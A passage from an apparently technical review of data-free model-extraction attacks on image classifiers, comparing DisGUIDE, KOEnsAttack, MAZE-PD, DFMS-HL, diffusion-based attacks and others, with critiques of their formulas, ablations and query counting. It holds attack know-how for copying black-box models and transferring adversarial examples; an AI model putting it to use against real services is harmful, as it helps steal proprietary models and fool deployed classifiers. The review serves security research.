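$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_D + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\log\omega_k.$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over the batch and both substitutes. The loss is lowest when every $\omega_k$ equals $1/K$. As in DaST, it balances the labels that the substitutes assign, not those that the target assigns. Rosenthal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100. *CaBaGe* (2024) later addressed class balance with several generators.

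The training schedule also makes better use of each query. In each round, the attacker updates the generator once, queries the target on one new batch, and trains both substitutes on it. The attacker then trains them on three more batches drawn at random from up to a million stored images and labels. MAZE also uses this technique, called experience replay.

With replay, DisGUIDE updates the substitutes four times for each generator update, but only one of those four updates uses new queries. Dual Student did best on CIFAR-10 with five substitute updates per generator update, reaching 91.34%, compared with 66.59% with one and 76.05% with ten. DisGUIDE comes close to that ratio with a fifth of the queries per round. At a batch size of 256, 8 million queries allow 31,250 rounds of DisGUIDE, compared with 6,250 of Dual Student.

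With soft labels and 8 million queries, replaying five batches per round instead of one raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.3% to 93.7%, but also raised the running time from 7.0 to 15.2 hours. The number of stored images hardly affected accuracy, which was still 93.06% with only 50,000 kept.

Rosenthal and colleagues ran each main experiment five times and compared the averages with the figures published for earlier attacks. DFMS-SL is the soft-label version of DFMS-HL.

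| Dataset and labels | Queries | DisGUIDE | Earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 20 million | 94.02% ± 0.25 | DFME 88.10%, DFMS-SL 91.24% |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 8 million | 87.93% ± 1.74 | DFMS-HL 84.51% |
| CIFAR-100, soft | 10 million | 69.47% ± 0.88 | none |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 10 million | 62.04% ± 1.03 | DFMS-HL 43.56% |

In the soft-label test on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE came within about 1.5 points of the target's accuracy. It passed DFME's final accuracy after an average of 3.13 million queries. The hard-label result on CIFAR-100 used a ResNet-18 for both target and substitutes, to match the earlier test of DFMS-HL. With a ResNet-34 target, accuracy fell to 58.72%.

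It isn't clear how much of DisGUIDE's improvement over DFME comes from disagreement, because Rosenthal and colleagues didn't test DisGUIDE without its disagreement loss, or DFME with replay and a diversity loss. Dual Student uses nearly the same disagreement loss as DisGUIDE. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, it beat DFME by 3.2 points, while DisGUIDE beat DFME by 5.9. On CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE scored 24 points higher than Dual Student with half the queries. DisGUIDE's diversity loss, replay and more frequent generator updates probably explain most of that 24-point gap.

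They acknowledge that the two substitutes could, in principle, come to agree completely on wrong answers. They never saw this happen, and they suggest retraining if it does. But an attacker would notice the problem only if the agreement were complete. In the toy example, the generator could keep finding small differences near the boundary at 0.3 without ever reaching the second frog region.

DisGUIDE's two substitutes may be especially likely to share mistakes, because they have the same design and train on the same images. Only their random starting weights differ, apart from tiny numerical differences in the software. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, a single substitute averaged 87.33% accuracy, and adding the two substitutes' probabilities gave 87.93%. Combining classifiers that make different mistakes usually helps more than this, which hints that these two make similar ones.

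Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) found DisGUIDE less accurate and less steady when they reran it for *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*. With hard labels and 10 million queries, it reached 81.82% on CIFAR-10 and 50.21% on CIFAR-100. They say that the original experiments scaled the target's training images to between −1 and 1, the same range as the generator's output, and that the DisGUIDE paper doesn't mention this. They removed the scaling because an attacker wouldn't normally know the right range. The scaling may not explain the whole drop, since Rosenthal and colleagues had found that a related advantage, knowing how the service normalises its inputs, added only 0.09 points with soft labels. DFME also did far worse in the rerun than in its own paper, reaching 59.09% on CIFAR-10 after 30 million queries, so other settings might have lowered the accuracy of both attacks.

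In one run, DisGUIDE's substitute was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. An attacker without test images could stop at either point. This problem may be less serious in practice, because DisGUIDE lowers its learning rate after 80% of the budget, which would be at 8 million queries here. If Nguyen and colleagues kept that schedule, an attacker who used the full budget would avoid the worst swings in accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues found that final hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged only about one percentage point below the best accuracy during the run.

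Nguyen and colleagues blame the swings on a generator that changes too much between rounds. Their attack, MetaDFME, also uses two substitutes. In each round, it makes a temporary copy of the generator, trains the copy for two steps to increase disagreement, and uses the copy's images as queries. It then moves the permanent generator only part of the way towards the copy:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \epsilon\,(\hat\phi - \phi),$$

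where $\hat\phi$ are the copy's weights and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the move. MetaDFME reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100 in the same tests. Its advantage was larger earlier on. Over the second quarter of the query budget, it averaged 76.37% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.20% for DisGUIDE.

### KOEnsAttack: moving each image towards disagreement

In *KOEnsAttack*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025) remove disagreement from the generator's loss. They argue that a generator trained to balance disagreement against other goals can't explore the space of images thoroughly. They train their generator only for variety, and the attacker then adjusts each generated image until the two substitutes disagree on it. The attack uses only hard labels.

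The substitutes are a VGG-13 and an Inception-v3. Their designs are quite different, which should reduce the blind spot because they are less likely to make the same mistake on an image that neither has trained on. But Yang and colleagues don't compare this pair with two networks of the same design, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

They measure how alike the substitutes' outputs are with the cosine similarity,

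$$c(x) = \frac{S_1(x)\cdot S_2(x)}{\|S_1(x)\|\,\|S_2(x)\|},$$

which is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction. The paper calls this the discrepancy loss and prints the update as

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x c(x)\big).$$

A step in this direction raises the similarity, which moves the image towards agreement. For instance, outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) have a similarity of about 0.49, and outputs of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) have a similarity of about 0.94. The printed step would move an image from the first case towards the second. Yet the text says that the aim is to maximise the discrepancy, and elsewhere describes adding "reversed gradients". The correct update is almost certainly

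$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x c(x)\big).$$

Keeping the plus sign and defining the loss as $-c(x)$ would have the same effect. The results also support this reading, since moving images towards agreement would be a strange way to find the substitutes' mistakes.

The generator's diversity loss may contain another slip. As printed, it raises the entropy of the substitutes' predictions for each image separately, which favours images they are unsure about. Yang and colleagues say they want an even mix of classes, which DisGUIDE favours by averaging the predictions over the batch before computing the entropy.

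The attacker repeats the step a few times and queries the target only on the final image, so the intermediate images use no queries. Yuan and colleagues used a similar technique with one substitute, moving each image towards that substitute's class boundary. With two substitutes, the attacker can move images to where their boundaries differ. If the substitutes' top classes differ, at least one must be wrong about the target's label, and the attacker can use that label to correct it. More steps gave better results in the tests but took longer.

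### Does making the substitutes orthogonal help?

KOEnsAttack's other addition changes how the substitutes train. Each one learns the target's hard labels with cross-entropy, and a second loss pushes their scores for the remaining classes to be orthogonal, meaning perpendicular:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ol}} = \sum_i \big|\cos\big(M(S_1(x_i)),\,M(S_2(x_i))\big)\big|.$$

$M$ removes the logit for the class the target predicted. If one substitute gives the three remaining classes the logits (2, −1, 0) and the other gives them (1, 2, 0), the cosine is zero and there is no penalty. Both substitutes rank the same class first but rank different classes second.

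Yang and colleagues justify this by arguing about a case where the target and both substitutes are good classifiers. If each substitute's class boundaries are like the target's but as orthogonal as possible to the other substitute's, then an image that fools both substitutes is very likely to fool the target. The intuition is reasonable, because an image that fools two very different networks probably exploits something that other networks share.

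But the two conditions conflict, since two substitutes that both resemble the target closely must also resemble each other. For the logits, the conflict is easy to quantify. If the substitutes' vectors $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal, and $v$ is the target's vector for the same classes, then

$$\cos^2(a,v) + \cos^2(b,v) \le 1.$$

At most one of the two vectors can have a cosine with $v$ above 0.71. Their average could still match $v$ perfectly, which may be what the paper means by "complementary" knowledge. But hard labels contain no information about the target's scores for the other classes, so the loss does not push the average towards $v$.

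The loss also acts on logits, while an attack such as PGD follows gradients with respect to the image, and orthogonal logits don't imply orthogonal gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement Technology for Deep Image Recognition Based on Multi-Model Orthogonalization* uses a related idea for defence, making the loss fields of several models more orthogonal so that adversarial examples transfer less easily between them. In KOEnsAttack, lower transfer between the substitutes might make an image that fools both more likely to fool the target, but it would also make such images harder to find.

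The ablation shows how much each addition contributed. The baseline has both substitutes but doesn't use their disagreement. The table gives the share of targeted PGD examples that fooled the target.

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.16% | 49.00% | 29.82% | 0.66% |
| Orthogonality only | 85.72% | 55.44% | 36.60% | 1.31% |
| Moving images only | 90.80% | 93.74% | 58.31% | 8.19% |
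| Both | 92.07% | 95.44% | 60.48% | 15.22% |

Moving the images raises the CIFAR-10 success rate by almost 45 points. This is the best evidence that disagreement between substitutes is a useful signal, because the test holds everything else fixed, and no such test was reported for DisGUIDE. It doesn't show that moving images works better than putting disagreement in the generator's loss, as DisGUIDE does, although DisGUIDE reached only 69.46% against the same CIFAR-10 target in the paper's main comparison.

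Orthogonality adds 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 by itself, but only 1.7 when the images are also moved. This is partly because moving the images already reaches 93.74%, and the 1.7 points still remove about a quarter of the remaining failures. On CIFAR-100, which has plenty of room for improvement, orthogonality adds 2.2 points over moving the images alone. It makes a large difference only on Tiny-ImageNet, where it nearly doubles the targeted rate and raises the untargeted rate from 64.54% to 78.23%. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, so the smaller gains could be chance. They also found that the weight on the orthogonal loss made little difference by the end of training. They call this robustness, but a loss with only a small effect would also produce this result.

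These results suggest that orthogonality helps in some cases, but they give little support to the theory behind it. The loss might help by keeping the two networks from becoming too alike, since combining the gradients of varied networks often improves transfer. To test the theory directly, Yang and colleagues would need to check whether images that fool both substitutes are more likely to fool the target when the substitutes are trained with the orthogonal loss.

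## Starting from outside images or a pretrained image generator

Most of the generators described so far start with random weights, so the attacker's first queries to the target are images that look like noise. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call this the cold start problem and estimate that it wastes about 2,000 queries. They argue that attackers can avoid this because anyone can download a network that already generates realistic images.

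A warm-up of 2,000 queries uses only 0.01% of DFME's budget of 20 million, but the warm-up can last longer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, found that images from DFME and DisGUIDE still looked like noise after 5,000 queries, which is less than three rounds of training at DFME's usual settings. An attacker limited to a few thousand queries would get almost nothing from either method.

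### Are these attacks still data-free?

Whether an attack counts as data-free depends on what the attacker starts with. MAZE-PD, an extension of MAZE, starts with about 100 images from the target's own training set, so it isn't data-free under any definition. Kariyappa and colleagues call it a partial-data attack.

DFMS-HL, the attack from *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, can start with proxy images, which are real photographs of things outside the target's classes. Used this way, the attack is data-free only in the sense that no image comes from the target's training set. The proxies can still resemble the training images. For a CIFAR-10 target, the attacker used 40 CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10's, such as furniture, flowers and trees, but the two datasets are closely related.

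DFMS-HL can also use computer-drawn shapes instead of photographs. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) counts synthetic images as proxy data, while Sanyal and colleagues consider their use data-free. Shapes meet the strict definition because a short program can draw them without learning from any pictures. But the program still reflects its author's knowledge that photographs tend to show objects with edges against a background.

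The hardest case is a pretrained diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Thesia and Suthar call their attack data-free because the attacker holds no proxy images. But the diffusion model was trained on an enormous number of real images, so using it breaks the strict rule just as starting from a pretrained classifier does. Testing the substitute before the first query is one way to see how much the diffusion model contributes. Shi and colleagues' substitute was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before it had learned anything from the target.

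This matters a great deal when comparing query counts, because a pretrained diffusion model has already learned from other data much of what DFME has to learn by querying the target. An attacker has little reason to care, since a diffusion model is as easy to download as any other software.

### MAZE-PD: a hundred images from the target's training set

MAZE-PD adds a third network, the critic $D$, which learns to give high scores to real images and low scores to generated ones. The generator then trains on two goals at once:

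$$\mathcal{L}_G = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) - \lambda D(x), \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

The first term is MAZE's disagreement loss, which still requires estimating the target's gradient. The second term rewards images that the critic scores as real. The attacker owns the critic, so training it uses no queries to the target.

Kariyappa and colleagues compared how many queries each version needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy.

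| Target's task | MAZE | MAZE-PD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | over 30 million | 2.5 million | over 12 times |
| Traffic signs | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million | 3 times |
| SVHN | 1.25 million | 0.675 million | 2 times |

These factors are rough because the tests covered only seven query budgets. The Fashion-MNIST row also conflicts with the paper's main results, where MAZE reached 91% of the target's accuracy with exactly 30 million queries. Still, a hundred images clearly help. With the full budget, MAZE-PD reached 97% to 100% of the target's accuracy on all four tasks.

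Papernot and colleagues' attack, starting from the same number of images, stayed below 30% on three of the four. Their attack sends only 6,400 queries, however, which makes the comparison less fair.

### DFMS-HL: staying close to proxy images

DFMS-HL drops the disagreement loss. It trains the generator as part of an ordinary GAN, with a discriminator $D$ that learns to tell proxy images from generated ones:

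$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a proxy image. The generator also trains on a class-diversity loss, later used by DisGUIDE, to spread its images across the classes. The substitute's probabilities and gradient replace the target's, as in DaST's label-control loss.

The attacker first trains the GAN on proxy images alone, then uses 50,000 queries to label a mix of proxy and generated images for training a first substitute. That substitute guides the generator towards more varied classes. The attacker then uses another 50,000 queries for a new substitute, and alternates single training steps between it and the generator until the query budget runs out.

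These are the results for a ResNet-34 target with 95.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Proxy images | Hard labels, 8 million queries | Soft labels, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |
| 10 of those classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.83% | not tested |
| Synthetic shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |

Only the broadest set of photographs has a clear advantage. House numbers and ten classes of real photographs both work about as well as shapes. Truong and colleagues had got only 66.6% by sending house numbers straight to the target, but they used far fewer distinct images. Real photographs helped more when the target was AlexNet, an older design with 82.52% accuracy. Forty classes gave 76.02%, ten gave 71.36% and shapes gave 65.70%.

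The choice of proxy images also matters more when the target has many classes. On CIFAR-100, where the target was 78.52% accurate, the substitute reached 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs as proxies and 43.56% with shapes. Sanyal and colleagues compare the 72.83% with the 75.62% of DeGAN, an earlier distillation method that has soft labels and the target's true gradient. They conclude that the substitute's gradient can effectively replace the target's. The result supports a narrower claim, that a generator with good proxies doesn't need the target's gradient much. DFMS-HL uses the substitute's gradient only for the class-diversity loss, and the rest of the generator's training signal comes from the discriminator.

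The images are easy to generate with a program that scatters triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses over a plain background, blurs the picture and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. Half of the 50,000 images have large shapes and half have small ones. In a test on a ResNet-18 target, large shapes alone gave 80.34% accuracy, small shapes alone gave 56.30% and the mixture gave 85.92%. An attacker without test images couldn't make this comparison and might well choose the small shapes. The choice of grey over colour is easier to justify, because an attacker can observe that the target's predictions are spread more evenly across its classes for grey images.

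The discriminator has to keep learning during the attack. When Sanyal and colleagues stopped updating it, accuracy on the AlexNet target fell from 67.03% to 57.06% and the generated images degenerated.

DFMS-HL uses proxy images mainly to train the generator. *STDatav2* (2025) also keeps them in the substitute's training data, alongside the generated images, to preserve some variety if the generator collapses to a narrow range of images. The attack also sorts images into pseudo-classes, which it forms itself, and uses these to control what the generator produces. Mixing proxy and generated images is an easy precaution, but it can't help with classes that neither source covers.

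### Asking a diffusion model for each class by name

Shi and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a widely available diffusion model, instead of training a generator. They give it prompts such as "a photo of a [class name]" and collect 200,000 images per dataset. They shrink these to the target's image size and pretrain the substitute on them without querying the target. Then they send a small sample, balanced across the classes, to the target once and train the substitute on the hard labels it returns.

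The target in their main CIFAR-10 test was 93.92% accurate.

| Queries to the target | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute accuracy | 80.6% | 81.5% | 84.2% | 87.9% |

The first 5,000 hard labels raise accuracy by less than a percentage point. This makes sense because the prompts already supply a label for every image, so the target's answer adds information only when it differs from the prompt. Soft labels help more, and 5,000 of them raise accuracy to 88.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 45.5% before any queries and 60.51% after 150,000 hard labels.

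The paper's headline comparison is with DFME and DisGUIDE after 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, when they scored only 10.51% and 12.57% because both need millions of queries. A test without pretraining better shows how useful the diffusion images are as queries. In that test, the substitute scored 47.9% after 5,000 queries, and pretraining added another 34 points. Since 47.9% is still far above DisGUIDE's score, realistic images are much better queries than a new generator's noise.

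With a larger budget of 200,000 queries, the substitute reaches 87.9%, matching DisGUIDE's result with 8 million, though against a different target. The query count excludes the 200,000 requests to the diffusion model, which cost money if the attacker uses a paid service.

In one test on ten kinds of birds, Shi and colleagues used only 30 queries, three per class, and the substitute reached 73.64%. A substitute built this way is an independent classifier for the same task rather than a copy of the target, so it will share the target's mistakes only where both networks tend to make them anyway.

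The adversarial-example experiments allow 150,000 queries and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, untargeted BIM succeeded 98.68% of the time with soft labels, the figure in the paper's abstract, but only 70.79% of the time with hard labels. The targeted rate with hard labels was almost the same, at 70.72%. This is odd, because fooling the target into any wrong class should be much easier than reaching a chosen one. Accuracy rose throughout pretraining, but attack success unexpectedly peaked within the first five epochs and then declined, so the most accurate substitute wasn't the best one for attacks.

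### DiMEx: searching for images that the target is unsure about

Shi and colleagues choose their images without looking at the target's answers. In DiMEx, those answers guide the search. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed description of each picture, called a latent, and decodes it into pixels at the end. DiMEx keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a latent $z$ whose image $G(z)$ makes the target as uncertain as possible:

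$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; -\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \log t_k, \qquad t = T(G(z)).$$

This is the entropy that Yuan and colleagues raised to reach a class boundary, except that they measured it on the substitute's output.

A latent has 16,384 values (4 × 64 × 64), which is too many to search directly. DiMEx therefore searches over a much shorter list of numbers, $\theta$, and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $A$ to get the latent, $z = A\theta$. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the entropy for untried values of $\theta$ and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The attacker uses these predictions to pick the next $\theta$, makes several slightly altered copies of its latent, decodes them into images and queries the target on them. The images and the target's answers become training data for the substitute, and the measured entropy improves the next prediction.

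The table shows fidelity, the substitute's agreement with the target on test images, for attacks with hard labels.

| Dataset and attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, DiMEx | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| SVHN, Knockoff Nets | 45.2% | 68.4% | 91.2% |
| SVHN, DFME | 35.6% | 75.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DiMEx | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Knockoff Nets | 15.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% |
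| CIFAR-100, DFME | 5.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% |

Randomly guessing among the ten digits would agree with the target about 10% of the time, and always answering "1", the most common digit in SVHN, would agree about 20% of the time. An agreement of 52.1% is well above chance, but the substitute still gives a different answer on nearly half the images, so it would be a poor replacement for the target. The advantage over Knockoff Nets, which sends existing photographs, is only seven points. By 100,000 queries, DFME has overtaken DiMEx on SVHN but not on CIFAR-100.

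It isn't clear that the search contributed to the 52.1%. A hard label contains no probabilities, so its entropy is zero for every image and gives the Gaussian process no information about which latents to choose. If the attacker saw only hard labels, the search was no better than picking latents at random, and the result reflects how useful Stable Diffusion's images are. With soft labels, where the search can work as described, agreement after 2,000 queries was 65.4%.

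The DFME figures are also hard to believe. Beetham and colleagues got 6.91% accuracy from DFME on CIFAR-100 with hard labels after 20 million queries, whereas Thesia and Suthar report 40.0% agreement after 100,000 queries. Thesia and Suthar's targets started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and their DFME figures might be so high because the substitutes did too. Either way, DiMEx's lead over DFME can't be combined with results from other papers.

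### When the outside images are the wrong ones

Real images can be only slightly better than noise as queries. When Kariyappa and colleagues attacked a Fashion-MNIST classifier with handwritten digits, the substitute was 47.26% accurate, compared with 37.59% when they used noise. MAZE reached 82.9% without any real images.

A weak starting point can also hold an attack back when queries are plentiful. A discriminator penalises the generator for making images unlike the proxies, which helps only if the informative images resemble the proxies. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, DisGUIDE, which uses no shapes or photographs, beat DFMS-HL with synthetic shapes by more than 18 points, with the same budget and network designs. With CIFAR-10 photographs as proxies, DFMS-HL beat DisGUIDE by almost 11 points. DisGUIDE also differs in other ways, including its second substitute and its replay of old queries.

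Thesia and Suthar motivate DiMEx with medical and industrial images, for which no public substitute exists, but they test it on digits, traffic signs and everyday objects, which are all common in Stable Diffusion's training data. Shi and colleagues' tests have the same limitation, so neither paper shows that a diffusion model helps where outside images are hardest to find.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealix*, tested a less familiar kind of image, satellite photographs sorted by land use. Class names make bad prompts for these images, because "a photo of a pasture" is likely to produce a view from the ground. Their attack starts with one real image per class and automatically searches for better prompts. It adjusts each prompt to match images that the target has put in the class and to avoid features of images that the target has put in other classes. It then generates ten images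 from the prompt and scores the prompt by the share of those images that the target assigns to the class. The attack keeps the best prompts for the next round. Across four datasets, this improved substitute accuracy by up to 22.2 points over attacks that used class names or handwritten prompts.

But better prompts can't make a diffusion model draw something it never learned, which is why Zhuang and colleagues found medical images difficult. The score may not reveal this problem. Micaelli and Storkey's classifiers labelled most images of pure noise as birds or frogs, so a prompt that produced only noise could get a high score for "frog".

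## Why generated images lose variety and labels become uneven

The noise images that Micaelli and Storkey tested were all different, yet their classifiers put most of them in two classes. Varied images can therefore have uneven labels, but papers on data-free attacks often fail to distinguish variety in images from variety in labels. Zhang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both use the term "model collapse", which can mean either a generator stuck on similar images or a substitute that has stopped learning.

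### Three ways for training to go wrong

Mode collapse means the generator produces only a narrow range of images, whatever noise it receives. Label imbalance means the target assigns most of the generated images to a few classes. Forgetting means the substitute loses what it learned from earlier images as the generator starts producing new ones.

Collapse, uneven labels and forgetting can each happen alone. A generator that keeps producing the same ten images, one of each digit, has collapsed, but its labels are even. Images of uniform noise are varied but have uneven labels. A generator could supply varied, evenly labelled images in every round and still cause forgetting if each round's images came from a different part of the image space.

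Label imbalance is the easiest to measure, because the attacker only has to count how often the target gives each label. To check for forgetting, the attacker can test the current substitute on stored images and answers, which takes no new queries. Researchers more often look for swings in accuracy on real test images. An attacker without real images can't do this, and swings can have other causes, such as a high learning rate.

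Researchers mostly use visual evidence to assess mode collapse. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *Delving into Data* (2021), and later Yang and colleagues plot their generated images with t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together on a plane. Both groups report that their images spread more widely than those of earlier attacks. But t-SNE distorts distances, so a wide spread is only weak evidence of variety.

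The failure is sometimes visible in the substitute's final accuracy. *CaBaGe*, co-written by Rosenthal, who led the work on DisGUIDE, tested DisGUIDE on a simple MNIST classifier. The substitute scored 11.35% in all nine runs. Of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are ones, so the substitute had almost certainly learned to label every image "1".

### Does the contest cause collapse?

In MAZE and DFME, the generator trains to raise the average disagreement over the images it produces. An average can't exceed its largest term:

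$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(G(z))\big] \;\le\; \max_x \mathcal{L}(x).$$

A generator reaches this limit if it always produces the single image with the highest disagreement, whatever its noise input. Suppose three kinds of image have disagreements of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. An equal mix averages 0.6, while producing only the first kind gives 0.9. At any one moment, the objective is therefore highest when the generator collapses to one kind of image. Training the substitute on that image counteracts the collapse, because the disagreement there eventually disappears and the generator is pushed toward other images.

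Cooperative training has a similar weakness. The loss $-\log s_y$ is lowest when the generator produces, for each class, only the image that the substitute most confidently classifies as that class. Removing the competition between the generator and the substitute therefore doesn't by itself encourage varied images.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that the contest causes collapse even with unlimited queries. Their evidence is the two training runs described earlier, in which DaST's losses oscillated and DFME's substitute had a loss near zero while its accuracy stalled. The DFME run looks more like collapse. A substitute with low accuracy must differ from the target on many images, so a loss near zero means the generator isn't producing them. The DaST run shows instability, which needn't involve a narrow range of images. Thesia and Suthar also list unstable convergence as DaST's main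 limitation. But Zhang and colleagues plot their results against training epochs instead of queries, and they don't name the dataset.

The same paper reports success rates for untargeted BIM on MNIST when the older attacks had 500 times as many queries.

| Attack | 20,000 queries | 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| DaST, soft labels | 29.56% | 58.55% |
| DaST, hard labels | 27.45% | 38.58% |
| DFME, soft labels | 70.18% | 90.36% |
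| DFME, hard labels | 68.89% | 70.85% |

With soft labels, both attacks improve by 20 points or more when given more queries, which suggests that collapse is not inevitable. With hard labels, DFME barely improves, and its success rates with FGSM and PGD are lower at 10 million queries than at 20,000. More queries don't help much if the black-box model's answers contain too little information to train the generator.

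On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, there is good evidence that small query budgets are to blame. Truong and colleagues' method, DFME, used the same contest and reached 88.1% accuracy with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million. When Nguyen and colleagues reran DFME, it did much worse but still didn't collapse. Over a 30-million-query run, its average accuracy rose every quarter, from 22.94% in the first to 56.97% in the last. In Yang and colleagues' tests, DFME's targeted PGD attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 85.24% of the time after 8 million queries. Zhang and colleagues had measured 16.80% after 250,000 queries, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

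This explanation fits MNIST less well. In Nguyen and colleagues' rerun, DFME averaged 58.89% in the second quarter of a 3-million-query budget and 56.51% in the last, against a target with 95.06% accuracy. This looks like the stall Zhang and colleagues describe, but it might partly reflect a mismatch between the generator's and target's pixel ranges, since Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left the target's images unscaled.

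Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the attacker not measuring the disagreement accurately enough. Experiments with exact gradients test this explanation by removing the estimation error while keeping the contest. In *MAZE*, exact gradients made a negligible difference at 30 million queries. But after only a million queries on CIFAR-10, MEGEX, using exact gradients, reached more than twice DFME's accuracy. The contest can therefore work with far fewer queries when each one provides more information.

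Even with full access to the teacher, training a generator only on disagreement between teacher and student appears to suit some tasks and not others. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (Binici, Pham and colleagues, 2021) compares distillation methods that have this access. On Fashion-MNIST, the method of Fang and colleagues, which uses disagreement alone, produced a student with 70.0% accuracy. Binici and colleagues also train their generator to produce classes evenly and to make images that the teacher classifies confidently, and their student reached 92.3%. On CIFAR-10, disagreement alone did better, with 93.3% against 91.3% for the combined loss.

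Another reason to doubt that the contest is the main problem is that IDEAL, the cooperative attack, may have used far more than the 250,000 queries reported for its 68.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. While preparing *CaBaGe*, Rosenthal and his co-authors found that IDEAL's code sends the target shifted and mirrored versions of each image but counts them all as one query. On CIFAR-10 there are 9 horizontal shifts, 9 vertical shifts and 2 mirrorings, so the attack could send up to 162 versions of each image, or about 40 million queries in total. Vo and colleagues came close to the published accuracy when they reran the attack, but if they used the same code, they would have undercounted queries in the same way.

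With this step removed, IDEAL reached only 20.40% on a ResNet-34 target, compared with 18.05% for DisGUIDE, whose generator competes with its substitutes. On CIFAR-100 with 2 million queries, IDEAL reached 7.94% and DisGUIDE 32.65%. The corrected version may slightly understate IDEAL's performance because it removes the altered images entirely, while an attacker could still train on them, reusing the original image's label without a new query. It was also run only once per target. Still, the results suggest that 250,000 hard labels are too few for either kind of training on CIFAR-10.

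A barely trained generator can look as if it has collapsed. After 5,000 queries, DFME's generator was still close to its random starting state, but Shi and colleagues took the noisy images from DFME and DisGUIDE at that point as a sign of collapse.

### Spreading the images across the classes

DaST tries to balance the labels by giating the generator a separate branch for each class. Most later attacks instead use an entropy term, such as DisGUIDE's diversity loss. This term trains the generator to raise $H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k \log \bar p_k$, where $\bar p$ is the substitute's average output over a batch and $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, an average output of (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325, and (0.5, 0.5) has the maximum entropy, 0.693.

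The average hides how it came about. In the table, the substitute gives a "clear" image a probability of 1 for its class.

| Batch of ten images | Average output | Entropy of the average | Average entropy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clear cats | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Nine clear cats, one clear dog | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0 |
| Five clear cats, five clear dogs | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 |
| Ten images that are half cat, half dog | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

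A batch in which every image is ambiguous scores as high as a balanced batch of clear images. The ambiguous images could even all be copies of one image, so a high score doesn't rule out mode collapse.

Zhang and colleagues' attack has a second term that penalizes ambiguous images by requiring the generator to make images that the substitute assigns to a requested class. DisGUIDE has no such term. In a two-class task, if one of its substitutes classifies an image as a cat with certainty and the other classifies it as a dog with certainty, their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5). A generator that repeated this one image would get the best possible score for both disagreement and balance, at least until the substitutes learned the image's label.

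The formula printed for MetaDFME probably has the same error as KOEnsAttack's. Both formulas use the entropy of each image's prediction, shown in the last column of the table, although Nguyen and colleagues describe their loss in words as the entropy of the batch average. The printed formulas would give ten clear images of cats the same score as five of cats and five of dogs, so they wouldn't balance the classes at all. Anyone rebuilding the attacks from the papers would need to average the predictions before computing the entropy.

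All these attacks use the substitute's predictions to determine which class an image belongs to. If the substitute splits a batch evenly between cats and dogs while the target classifies nine tenths of the images as cats, the entropy term is already at its best value and doesn't correct the imbalance. Binici and colleagues avoid this in distillation by computing the entropy from the teacher's outputs, but that requires the teacher's gradient. An attacker can count the target's labels but can't tell from the counts how to change the generator.

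Despite this flaw, the entropy term helps. Zhang and colleagues removed it and measured how often the attack still succeeded.

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the entropy term | 77.13% | 99.26% | 94.36% |
| Without it | 72.45% | 93.78% | 90.16% |

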